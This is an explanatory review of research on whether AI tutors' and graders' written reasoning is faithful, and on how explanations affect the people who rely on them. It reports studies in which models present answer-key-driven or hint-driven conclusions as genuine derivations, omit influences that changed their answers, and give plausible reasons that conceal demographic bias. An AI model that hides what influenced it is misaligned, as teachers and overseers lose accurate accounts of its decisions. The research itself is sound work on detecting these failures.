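Tutors often have information that students don't, such as an answer key or the expert solution that Copa compares with students' code. A tutor could take its answer from the key and write an explanation that looks like a derivation. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Masked Truncated Reasoning Audits for Answer-Key Dependence in LLM Tutors*, looked for this by truncating explanations of 1,000 school maths problems. They used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model with 3 billion parameters, in three conditions:

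| Condition | What the model saw | Share of final answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | The problem | 0.782 |
| Correct key | The problem and a private note with the right answer | 0.891 |
| Wrong key | The problem and a private note with the right answer plus one | 0.613 |

With either key, the instructions told the model to use the note only as private context and to write "as if deriving the answer from the problem".

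The researchers then gave the model the first 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of each explanation and made it answer immediately. An answer passed if it was correct. They plotted the passes against the share of the explanation shown and measured the area under the curve:

**area = Σ (f₂ − f₁) × (p₁ + p₂) / 2**

Here *f₁* and *f₂* are neighbouring checkpoints, such as 0.75 and 1.00, and *p₁* and *p₂* are their pass rates. For a single problem, each pass rate is 0 or 1. A larger area means the model could give the right answer earlier. The maximum area is 0.90 because the curve starts at 0.10.

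In one problem, Pamela uses an ounce of sunscreen per hour and spends 4 hours a day outside for 8 days, so she needs 32 ounces, or four 8-ounce bottles. When the model saw only the question, it did not pass until it had the full explanation, so the area was (1.00 − 0.75) × (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.125. With the correct key, it passed at every checkpoint and the area was 0.90.

The key was still in the prompt when the model gave its early answers, so it could copy the 4 from there. Across the 1,000 problems, the model was right 99.8% of the time with the key and no explanation. The early answers therefore don't show that the explanation written with the key gave the answer away in its first few words, or that the model had settled on the answer before writing the rest.

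The researchers therefore kept each explanation exactly as it was, but masked the key by removing it from the prompt before asking for early answers. In the sunscreen problem, the model now answered 8 after a quarter of the explanation and 5 after three quarters, and got to 4 only at the end. Across all the problems, accuracy after 10% of the explanation fell from 0.997 to 0.126, close to the 0.113 for explanations written without a key. The median area fell from 0.900 to 0.375, the same as without a key. (An explanation that first passes at 75% has an area of 0.375.)

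So the early answers came from the key, not the explanation. The model may still have used the key to write its explanation. If it had worked toward 4 from the start but stated it only in the last line, the masked curve would look just as ordinary.

The wrong key gives better evidence of influence. It lowered accuracy from 0.782 to 0.613, and 272 of the 387 wrong answers matched the planted value. In those cases, a student would have seen an apparent derivation of a number that came from the key. But the model still answered 613 problems correctly with the wrong key, and it got 109 wrong even with the correct one. Its own working probably influenced many of these answers, although the audit didn't test this by editing the steps.

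The audit used one small model and one set of problems with short numerical answers. The planted answer was always one too high, which may be easier to accept than an absurd number. The model was also told to write as if it were deriving the answer, so the study can't show how often a tutor would disguise its use of a key without that instruction. Researchers use hint tests to study whether models disclose such influences on their own.

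### Is reasoning more trustworthy on hard problems?

Some researchers argue that a model's written reasoning is more trustworthy when the task is too hard for the model to do without it. A model that can answer directly from the question does not need to use what it writes. But to add 16 numbers, a model may have to write down running totals and use them in later steps. If it does, changing a total should change the answer.

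Lanham and colleagues found that reasoning changed answers to addition problems less often when there were fewer numbers to add and when the model was larger. On seven of their eight other tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of a 175-billion-parameter model. Difficulty therefore depends on the model, and when a school upgrades to a better tutor, reasoning that affected the old tutor's answers may not affect the new one's.

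Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest recent evidence for the argument in *Reasoning Theater*. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, two large reasoning models whose full written reasoning researchers can read. At each point in the text, they used a probe to predict the model's final answer, made the model answer early, and had another language model judge whether the text so far indicated an answer.

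On general exam questions that mostly need recall, the probe and the early answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the reader could tell what the answer would be. On graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the gap between how fast the probe and the reader improved. A figure near zero means that the visible reasoning kept pace with what the probe could detect:

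| Model | Recall questions | Graduate science |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The gap almost disappears for DeepSeek-R1 on hard questions, but for GPT-OSS it only halves.

The two sets of questions differ in more than difficulty, so Resck and colleagues kept the questions the same and changed the language. They tested four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters in eight languages, from English to Yoruba, which has far less text for a model to learn from. On questions that need knowledge, replacing one word of the reasoning with its opposite affected the probability of the original answer for 4% of items in English and 35% in Yoruba. This fits the argument, as does the lack of such an overall trend on questions that need reasoning, mostly maths, where a model has to work out the answer in any language.

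However, the models produced valid reasoning and answers for only 35% of questions in Yoruba, compared with 97% in English, so the Yoruba responses included in the comparison may be unusual. The models also relied on their reasoning more in languages where they were less confident overall, but within a language they didn't rely on it more when they were less confident about an answer. If the same is true of tutors, a teacher couldn't use a tutor's low confidence in one diagnosis as a sign that its written reasons affected that diagnosis.

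Other evidence weakens the argument that written reasoning determines the answer. On several hard benchmarks, *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) found that 32% to 67% of the reasoning text came after the model's predicted answer had changed for the last time. The earlier text may still have helped the model reach that answer, and some of the later text may have been useful checking. But a reader who sees only the finished text can't tell where the predicted answer stopped changing.

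In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) define "faithfulness" more specifically. They map which earlier steps logically support each new step, then measure how much the model also depends on other steps. If a model's fifth step follows from its second but also depends on an irrelevant third, the extra dependence counts as unfaithful. On maths and multi-step questions, this kind of unfaithfulness in the final answer was associated with greater uncertainty but only weakly related to correctness. If uncertainty is a sign of difficulty, hard problems may make a model depend on its written reasoning without making the stated logic a better guide to how the model uses it.

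A model can also need its reasoning as a whole but not every sentence in it. In Basu and Chakraborty's tests, reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy on school maths by 55 percentage points, but deleting a sentence changed its answer only 3.6% of the time. If a model writes "5 × 6 = 30" and then "so she has 30 apples", deleting either sentence leaves the result in the other. The argument from difficulty is therefore better evidence that the reasoning affected the answer than that a particular sentence did, and a teacher usually wants to know about the particular sentence.

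### A short choice: question or hint

A tutor can choose between asking a student a question and giving a hint without keeping running totals. None of these studies edited a tutor's reasoning to see whether its choice would change. The closest evidence is about other simple choices.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how two small reasoning models chose between using a software tool and replying directly. They trained a probe to predict this choice from the models' activations just before any reasoning began. Given one case where the model went on to use a tool and one where it didn't, the probe could tell them apart over 90% of the time.

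The researchers then steered the activations towards the opposite choice, which changed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the benchmark. The written reasoning often justified the new choice. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool available was for setting the volume. The model normally explained that it couldn't play music. After steering, it wrote reasoning that ended in setting the volume to 100. If a tutor's choices form in this way, something could push it towards giving a hint instead of asking a question, and its reasons for the hint could sound just as convincing.

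However, a probe's success doesn't prove that the model has decided. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) found that a probe may detect the option a model is about to mention instead of the one it will choose, although in one setting the probe mostly detected the final answer. For example, if a tutor is about to write "a hint would give too much away" and then ask a question, a probe could detect "hint". This explanation is less likely for a probe that reads the activations before the model writes any text, and the steering results don't depend on whether the explanation is true.

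Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, studied a choice closer to tutoring: whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation or stay silent. They mention a tutor deciding whether to interrupt a struggling student as a similar case. Their main model, Qwen3-8B, can answer with or without reasoning first:

| Qwen3-8B | Spoke when it should have stayed silent | Stayed silent when it should have spoken |
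|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 98.9% | 2.6% |
| With reasoning | 23.2% | 57.9% |

Reasoning clearly affected the decisions here, because without it the model spoke almost every time. A developer who turns on reasoning so that teachers can inspect a tutor may therefore also change the tutor's choices. A version that the researchers trained to decide directly made better decisions overall than the reasoning version, but it gave no reasons to inspect.

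Mendi and Bent's probes could read the reasoning version's decision only during its reasoning, whereas Esakkiraja and colleagues could usually predict the choice before the reasoning began. The studies used different models and tasks, so they don't establish when a tutor would decide. Mendi and Bent also warn that common tests can mislead when one choice is rare. Speaking was the right choice at only about 13% of the moments in their data, so a probe that always predicted silence would be right 87% of the time. Removing the reasoning can also switch the model into a different way of answering, so it is hard to tell whether the content of the reasoning mattered.

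A tutor's written reasons for choosing a question or a hint probably often matter less to its decision than they appear to, though this is an inference. Copa, for example, could have chosen its question about the falling package from the students' message alone. The reasoning may matter more in harder cases. Basu and Chakraborty found that deleting a sentence of the reasoning had more effect when a review contained conflicting cues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. For three models whose reasoning had otherwise seemed mostly decorative, deleting a sentence in these cases changed the answer 28% to 35% of the time. A student who uses the right method but gets the wrong answer gives a tutor similarly mixed evidence.

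The diagnosis behind a tutor's choice may also depend more on written reasoning than the choice does. To work out how a student got 5/12 from 2/3 + 3/4, a tutor has to find the common denominator, test possible mistakes and compare the results. A model might need to write down some of these steps, although a strong one could probably do them all without writing.

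## Do models disclose what influenced them?

Truncating or editing a tutor's log entry can't reveal an influence that the entry omits, such as last month's note in the fractions example. In a hint test, researchers look for omissions by adding a known influence.

### How a hint test works

Suppose a multiple-choice question asks for 2/3 + 3/4 and offers (A) 5/7, (B) 17/12, (C) 5/12 and (D) 7/12.

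1. The model answers the question as it stands and chooses B.
2. The researcher asks again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is A.
3. If the model now chooses A, the researcher counts the hint as having influenced it.
4. The researcher checks whether the model's reasoning mentions the professor's suggestion.

The disclosure rate covers only the answers that the hint changed:

**disclosure rate = changed answers whose reasoning mentions the hint / all changed answers**

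If a hint changes 50 answers out of 200, and the reasoning mentions the hint in 20 of those, the disclosure rate is 40%. The other 150 answers don't count, because nothing shows that the hint affected them. The hint normally points to a wrong answer, so the model is less likely to have chosen that answer without it, although a few answers may still change by chance.

When the model leaves the hint out of its reasoning, it usually gives another justification for the new answer. In this example, it might add the numerators and the denominators to get 5/7. A teacher reading that would attribute the mistake to poor arithmetic, when it came from the professor's hint.

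Turpin and colleagues ran an early test of this with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They put the correct option in the same position in all of the prompt's example questions. According to Barez and colleagues, the models then often picked that position even when it was wrong, which lowered accuracy by as much as 36%, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern.

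*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) reports how often reasoning models disclosed a hint in the prompt that had changed their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a lack of space doesn't seem to explain the omissions. Training a model to reason may still make disclosure more likely. Barez and colleagues cite a test in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which had no such training.

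### Disclosure rates in 2026

The largest recent comparison comes from Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, who ran 498 questions through 12 models that anyone can download or access through a shared service. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as the judge, decided whether the reasoning disclosed each hint:

| Type of hint | What the model saw | Answers changed | Disclosure rate |
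|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags in the question label this as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic marking system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Unethical | This answer came from unauthorised access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

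The consistency hint most resembles a tutor's stored note, since both state what the model concluded before. This hint had the lowest disclosure rate, only 16.7% for GPT-OSS-120B.

Across all hints, the disclosure rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference. Young's hints were blunter than Anthropic's, which may have made them easier to mention.

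Disclosure rates for misleading hints may not apply to helpful ones. Young cites a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An answer key or a correct note about a student is a helpful hint, so an AI tutor might mention it much less often than tests with misleading hints suggest.

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested 11 models in December 2025 and found that they mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. The rate was 2.0% for GPT-5.2 and 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates aren't comparable with Young's because Mehta counted every trial, including those in which the model ignored the hint and had less to disclose.

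Mehta also tried to get the models to disclose more. Telling them that researchers were monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference. Telling them to look for hints and report them raised the rate to 100%, but accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points and the models followed the misleading hints more often. They also appeared to report hints in 68.2% of questions that contained none. Some of these may be counting errors, because Mehta searched for words such as "hint" and "notice" and could have counted "I notice no hints" as a report. A developer who tells a tutor to list everything that influenced it should still expect some of the list to be wrong.

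When Mehta asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, they said yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes that the models saw the hints and did not mention them. But the question is strongly leading, and a model can reread the original prompt before replying, so a yes is weak evidence of how it reached its first answer.

### The judge changes the result

Disclosure rates also depend on what counts as disclosure. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three automatic judges to the same 10,276 answers:

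| Judge | Method | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | Searches for 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested" | 74.4% |
| Keywords and panel | Sends any reasoning without a match to three language models, which vote | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Judges whether the hint served as a reason for the answer | 69.7% |

The highest and lowest rates are 12.9 percentage points apart. The keyword figure of 74.4% is the least certain, because the paper's results for each type of hint imply an overall rate of about 82%.

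The judges disagree mainly about reasoning that mentions a hint without relying on it. Suppose a model writes, "The professor says A. Adding the tops gives 5 and adding the bottoms gives 7, so A." A keyword search counts this as disclosure, but a stricter judge might not, because the text presents the arithmetic as the reason.

The gap was widest for the professor hint, where the keywords and panel found disclosure in 97.3% of cases and Claude found it in 53.9%. In 883 cases only the keywords and panel found disclosure, and in 2 cases only Claude did. Agreement between the two methods was barely above chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.06 (on the same scale as QWK).

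The choice of judge also changed which models appeared to disclose the most. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first according to the keywords and panel but seventh according to Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% or 74.8%, depending on the judge, compared with the 39% Anthropic had reported using different hints. Young compared the judges with each other and not with human labels, so the results can't show which judge is most accurate.

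The stricter standard is more useful to a teacher. If a log entry only mentions last month's note, the teacher can't tell whether the diagnosis came from the note or from today's work.

### Is an incomplete account unfaithful?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought isn't an adequate explanation unless someone has tested it. A hint that changes an answer is one of its causes, so a reader who doesn't know about the hint will credit the wrong reasons. In one case they describe, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote what looked like a normal derivation, but its internal activity showed that it had chosen an intermediate value of 0.8 by working backwards from 4.

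They expect such omissions to continue as models improve, because a language model computes along many routes at once and one line of argument can describe only a few of them. They still think chains of thought are useful for communication and for monitoring models, but that a convincing one can give people a false sense of transparency, especially in medicine and law.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) replies to an earlier version of this argument and argues that hint tests treat an incomplete account as a false one. Any explanation in words has to compress the model's enormous calculation, so it will omit some real causes. A professor's suggestion might lead a model to work through a problem differently, and the written steps could describe that work accurately without mentioning the professor.

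Researchers repeated the usual hint test with three small models. In at least 80% of the answers that changed, the reasoning didn't mention the hint. They then ran other tests on those cases.

One test replaced the reasoning with three dots, which changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many of the settings tested, and in up to 60%. Another made the model forget one reasoning step at a time. For Llama-3.2-3B, forgetting a step changed the answer in at least half of the testable cases. By these measures, much of the reasoning that had failed the hint test was faithful, because it had affected the answer.

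Next they asked whether the models would mention the hint if they had more chances. They generated 128 responses to each question and calculated the probability that at least one of *k* responses would disclose the hint:

**faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)**

Here *n* is the number of responses in which the answer changed to the hinted one, *c* is the number of those that mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. If 2 of 10 such responses mention the hint, one chosen at random has a 0.2 chance of mentioning it. The chance that at least one of five mentions it is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78.

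Gemma-3-4B reached about 0.9 for 16 responses with the professor hint, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. Extra responses made little difference when the hints were in metadata or visual markers. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise for the professor hint as a sign that the shorter accounts were incomplete rather than false.

This is the weakest part of their case. The score can't fall as *k* increases, so a rise alone is not evidence. A model that mentioned the hint at random in 13% of its responses would also reach about 0.9 after 16 responses. The results for the other hints would be flat if the models almost never mentioned those hints. A teacher also normally reads only one log entry rather than 16.

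Their last experiment separates two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. It may act directly, or it may change the reasoning, which then changes the answer:

**direct effect = P(hint, original reasoning) − P(no hint, original reasoning)**

**indirect effect = P(no hint, new reasoning) − P(no hint, original reasoning)**

P is the probability of the hinted answer, and the new reasoning is what the model wrote after seeing the hint. Suppose the hinted answer is 5/7, and the model gives it a probability of 0.10 with no hint and its original reasoning. Adding the hint while keeping the original reasoning raises the probability to 0.30, so the direct effect is 0.20. Supplying the new reasoning without the hint raises it from 0.10 to 0.45, so the indirect effect is 0.35.

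With the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably different from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. So the reasoning text did affect the answers. But a passage arguing for 5/7 will tend to make 5/7 more likely whether it records genuine working or an excuse built around the hint, so the false derivation in the trigonometry problem might pass this test too.

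Two larger models gave broadly similar results, though in some settings their reasoning omitted the hint less often, as little as 65% of the time. With the metadata hint, Qwen3-32B's reasoning made the hinted answer less likely. The automatic judge was inaccurate: only 36% of the mentions it flagged were real, and it detected only 31% of the real mentions. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the first two tests on reasoning that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

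The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Both recommend causal tests, and Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful.

Barez and colleagues disagree with Zaman and Srivastava mainly about what "faithful" means, and no experiment will settle which definition is right. Barez and colleagues require completeness, so an account that omits a hint that changed the answer is unfaithful, however accurate the rest is. Zaman and Srivastava require the text to match the computation behind the decision, which an incomplete account can do.

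Experiments can settle how often models omit a hint, how much the written reasoning affects the answer, and whether the findings extend to stronger models. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests may overstate unfaithfulness but argue that any notable amount is dangerous. That is a judgement about acceptable risk, which depends on how the model is used.

When an AI tutor's explanation leaves out something that influenced its decision, the omission matters most if the teacher would have objected to that influence. A teacher would have objected to the influence of last month's note, but not to the lookup for 36 + 59.

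### Comparing statements with activations

A hint test infers an influence from a changed answer. Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, looked for the influence in a model's activations and compared it with the text. For each response, a probe predicted whether the hint had influenced the answer, and a language model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged it. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

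| | Text acknowledges the hint | Text doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Probe finds influence | 10.8% | 27.0% |
| Probe finds no influence | 4.6% | 57.6% |

The text and the probe agree in 68.4% of cases, but most of those are cases with no influence and nothing to report. Hong and colleagues therefore score the two kinds of agreement separately and average them:

**F1 = 2 × agreements / (2 × agreements + disagreements)**

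This gives 21.6 / (21.6 + 31.6), or 0.41, for responses with an influence and 115.2 / (115.2 + 31.6), or 0.78, for those without. The average is about 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.76 across three tasks and three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. For 23.6% of the problems in one task, long multiplication, Qwen3-8B wrote out coherent steps, but the probe indicated that it had recalled the answer directly.

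Hong and colleagues then trained the models with a reward for correct answers and another for agreement between the text and the probe. On the hint task, the most effective method raised the scores from 0.57–0.60 to 0.69–0.73, with almost no loss of accuracy. For Qwen3-8B, though, the largest change was that it stopped mentioning hints that had no effect according to the probe. This change made its text more accurate but did not disclose more of the real influences.

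On multiplication problems where agreement had improved, changing a written intermediate result changed the model's output 29% of the time before training and 72% afterwards. This suggests that training changed the calculation to use the written steps, and did not just teach the models to satisfy the probe.

The scores depend on the probes, which were right in 83% to 91% of test cases. Hong and colleagues confirmed the improvements with a second method for each task. On the hint task, however, the second method closely resembled the one that supplied the probe's training labels, so it was not an independent check.

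When Qwen3-8B wrote a long thinking text before its answer, it followed hints less often (10.3% of the time instead of 17.8%), but its agreement score fell from 0.586 to 0.352. The thinking text discussed the hint in about two-thirds of responses, including many where the probe found no influence. The judge counted a hint even when the model considered and rejected it, which probably explains some of these mismatches.

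When the probe found an influence, models acknowledged the hint somewhere in their full output more than 90% of the time, but in the final answer only 24% to 41% of the time. Training in thinking mode improved Qwen3-8B's agreement by 0.04 to 0.08. For a second reasoning model, only one of four changes was a statistically reliable improvement.

Young found a similar gap across 12 models with a rough keyword search. The thinking text mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases and the final answer in 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. The gap may be smaller for a tutor that has to explain its decisions, because a reply to a multiple-choice question can be too short to leave much room for disclosure. But where the reasoning is hidden, the teacher may see only the final answer, which discloses less than the reasoning does.

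### When the influence is the student's identity

A student's name, race or first language can influence a grader without anyone intending it to. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning*, a 2025 survey, describes an experiment by Warr in which ChatGPT 3.5 scored identical writing paired with different descriptions of the student. According to the survey, scores were lower when the description mentioned a low-income background or an under-performing public school.

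*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) gives an example in which ChatGPT scored a third-grade essay higher when the prompt called the student "White" than when that one word was changed to "Black". Its feedback differed too. A language model can score the same essay differently on two runs, so this single example can't show how large or common the effect is.

Removing the label may not stop a student's identity from influencing the model. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) cites research in which language models inferred students' identities from their essays. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) found larger scoring errors for non-native English speakers when the model correctly identified them as non-native. This doesn't prove that the identification caused the errors, since essays with more obvious signs of a second language may also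 be harder to score.

These findings are about scores and feedback and don't show whether the grader's justification mentioned the student's identity. The closest evidence on disclosure comes from simulated university admissions.

In *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025) had four small models admit or reject invented applicants and briefly justify each decision. In a sample of 60,000 justifications, the models often cited whether applicants were the first in their family to attend college (66.8%) or qualified for a fee waiver (43.9%). They seldom cited the type of school (10.6%) or ZIP code (5.1%).

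This order roughly matches how much each factor mattered when the models decided without giving reasons. A fee waiver multiplied the odds of admission by 1.86 to 5.87, while moving up one quintile in ZIP code income raised them by only 3% to 8%. So the models tended to cite the strong influences and omit the weak ones. But these are totals over many applicants, so we can't tell from them whether any one justification named what affected that decision.

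*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) compares decisions and reasons case by case. The researchers' software generates a list of attributes that might matter, writes two versions of each application that differ in one of them, and tests for a consistent difference in the decisions. Where the decision changes, another language model checks whether the reasoning cites the attribute as a justification. Just repeating the applicant's name doesn't count. A bias is labeled "unverbalized" if the reasoning cites it in no more than 30% of these cases, so an unverbalized bias may still be disclosed occasionally.

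One study tested seven models on 1,500 invented university applications. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, favoured applicants from racial or ethnic minorities, usually without citing this as a reason. Three favoured women, also usually without citing gender. Admission rates differed by 2.6 to 6.0 percentage points. The grading examples showed the opposite pattern, so a school can't assume it knows which students an undisclosed influence would help.

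The same researchers' loan test shows why a reader might miss such an influence. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two applications that were identical except for one sentence about religion. It rejected one, describing the applicant's debts as an insurmountable problem, and approved the other, saying that good credit outweighed the same debts. Neither explanation cited religion, and each would look reasonable by itself. An AI grader could likewise call a missing common denominator a serious gap for one student and a small slip for another.

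Grok 4.1 Fast disclosed such factors much more often. Arcuschin and colleagues found no undisclosed bias in its admissions decisions, largely because its reasoning cited most demographic factors, sometimes as a point in the applicant's favour ("adds diversity value"). The decisions were still biased, but a reader could see the biases and object to them.

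## Do written reasons help teachers judge an AI's decisions?

A rationale that leaves out part of what influenced a decision could still help a teacher if it made a bad decision easier to spot. Researchers test this by measuring three outcomes, and people often take one as evidence of another. Trust is how much people believe the AI, which researchers usually measure with ratings. Accuracy is how often people's final decisions are right. Error-catching is how often people reject the AI's answer when it is wrong.

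Suppose an AI grader marks 100 answers and gets 80 right. A teacher who approves every mark is also right 80% of the time, but catches none of the 20 errors. A more sceptical teacher corrects 10 of the errors but also overturns 15 marks that were right, so this teacher's accuracy is 75%.

Over-reliance means following an AI's suggestion when it is wrong. Under-reliance means going against a suggestion that was right.

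### Trained tutors and a fallible AI

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, tested 95 people online, including 47 trained tutors and 48 other adults who signed up through Prolific, a website for study participants. Everyone judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Effective praise is specific and credits the student's effort, so "good job" isn't enough. Two experienced tutors had already labelled each item, and a learning scientist settled their disagreements.

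After some training, participants judged 20 items in each of five conditions. They saw the praise with no AI, with GPT-4's verdict as a label alone, or with the label plus written reasoning, highlighted phrases or both. The researchers chose the items so that GPT-4 was right on 16 of every 20. Each cell of the table gives the tutors' result first, then the other participants'.

| What participants saw | Accuracy | Wrong where the AI was wrong | Wrong where the AI was right | Seconds per item |
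|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 69.6% / 71.4% | 51.6% / 53.6% | 25.1% / 22.3% | 6.7 / 7.2 |
| Label | 70.3% / 74.2% | 66.0% / 75.5% | 20.6% / 13.4% | 5.9 / 6.9 |
| Label and reasoning | 72.6% / 74.8% | 75.0% / 79.7% | 15.6% / 11.5% | 10.3 / 11.9 |
| Label and highlighting | 70.7% / 76.2% | 65.4% / 79.2% | 20.2% / 9.9% | 11.1 / 12.6 |
| Label, reasoning and highlighting | 72.9% / 76.8% | 71.8% / 83.9% | 16.0% / 8.3% | 11.9 / 12.1 |

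Written reasoning made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Across the two groups, over-reliance rose and under-reliance fell (p = 0.004 for each). Highlighting had no significant effect on either.

The row with no AI is the baseline for the over-reliance figures. Tutors who saw no AI verdict misjudged 51.6% of the items that GPT-4 got wrong, so these items were hard for people too. A wrong label raised the error rate to 66.0%, and adding reasoning raised it to 75.0%. The reasoning therefore accounts for about 9 of the 75 percentage points.

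Neither type of explanation significantly changed accuracy, because the gains and losses largely cancelled out:

**accuracy = a × (1 − u) + (1 − a) × (1 − o)**

Here *a* is the share of items the AI gets right, *u* is how often people are wrong on those items, and *o* is how often they are wrong on the rest. For tutors, the label alone gives 0.8 × 0.794 + 0.2 × 0.340 ≈ 0.70, and adding reasoning gives 0.8 × 0.844 + 0.2 × 0.250 ≈ 0.73.

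Whether reasoning raises or lowers tutors' accuracy overall depends on how often the AI is right. If the tutors' error rates stayed the same, reasoning would lower their accuracy with any AI that was right less than about 64% of the time. A school that measured only accuracy could therefore judge the reasoning helpful with a strong grader and harmful with a weak one, even though teachers read it the same way in both cases.

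The explanations also slowed tutors down, from 5.9 seconds per item with the label to 10.3 with reasoning. That would add about 22 minutes over 300 short answers.

The tutors were less accurate overall than the other participants because they overrode the AI more often when it was right. They also over-relied on it less, but this difference was no longer significant with written reasoning alone. GPT-4 was 80% accurate, which was higher than the average of either group in every condition. The people checking its decisions therefore made them less accurate on average, although they caught some of its errors.

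These results come from only four AI errors per person in each condition. In three of the four, GPT-4 rejected effective praise. The researchers made sure the AI was right on the first five items so that participants wouldn't lose confidence in it. If people had seen its mistakes sooner, they might have followed it less.

### Why explanations help in some experiments

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found a similar effect outside education. They asked 308 American adults difficult yes-or-no questions and showed them answers from an invented AI called Theta, which was right half the time. When Theta gave no sources, adding an explanation raised agreement with its right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and with its wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. (The questions were counterintuitive, so the wrong answers looked more plausible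 from the start.)

Some of the explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, a share of roughly half. People still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. The contradictions occurred naturally and in only 3 of the 12 wrong explanations, so some of the difference may come from the questions.

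The AI graders described earlier sometimes made the same kind of mistake. When GPT-4 wrote that the student's wording was acceptable under the rubric but withheld the point anyway, a teacher could notice the contradiction. If the explanation had been consistent with the wrong mark, the teacher would not have had that clue.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that explanations can help people catch errors. They gave 80 university students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 answered six correctly and four incorrectly. When it was wrong, students chose the right answer in 22 of 80 cases (27.5%) if they saw only its answer, and in 38 of 80 (47.5%) if they also saw its explanation. Their overall accuracy was 48.5% without explanations and 72.5% with them, compared with 60%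 for the AI alone.

The improvement in accuracy is statistically significant, but it is less clear whether the improvement in error-catching is. The paper reports the same test statistic for both outcomes, so one is probably a copying error. Each condition had only 20 students.

The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles. In one study, 27 people answered, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation or a heatmap of the parts of the image that mattered to the model. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after people saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence stayed flat after the answer but rose after the explanation, so measuring confidence alone would have suggested that the explanations worked.

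Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared several kinds of explanation. They showed 125 high-school graduates science and maths problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek-R1. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones. Some saw the answer alone, and others also saw the model's full reasoning text, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments both for and against the answer.

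The next table shows these experiments on one scale. Each arrow runs from the result with the AI's answer alone to the result with the explanation added.

| Experiment and explanation | AI's errors caught | AI's right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, tutors, written reasoning | 34.0% → 25.0% | 79.4% → 84.4% |
| Chen and colleagues, others, written reasoning | 24.5% → 20.3% | 86.6% → 88.5% |
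| Kim and colleagues, explanation without sources | 21.8% → 17.2% | 67.2% → 78.2% |
| Palod and colleagues, argument for the answer | 45.8% → 42.0% | 60.4% → 74.0% |
| Palod and colleagues, full reasoning text | 45.8% → 46.0% | 60.4% → 75.0% |
| Palod and colleagues, arguments for and against | 45.8% → 53.1% | 60.4% → 67.7% |
| Cohen and colleagues, LSAT explanations | 27.5% → 47.5% | 62.5% → 89.2% |

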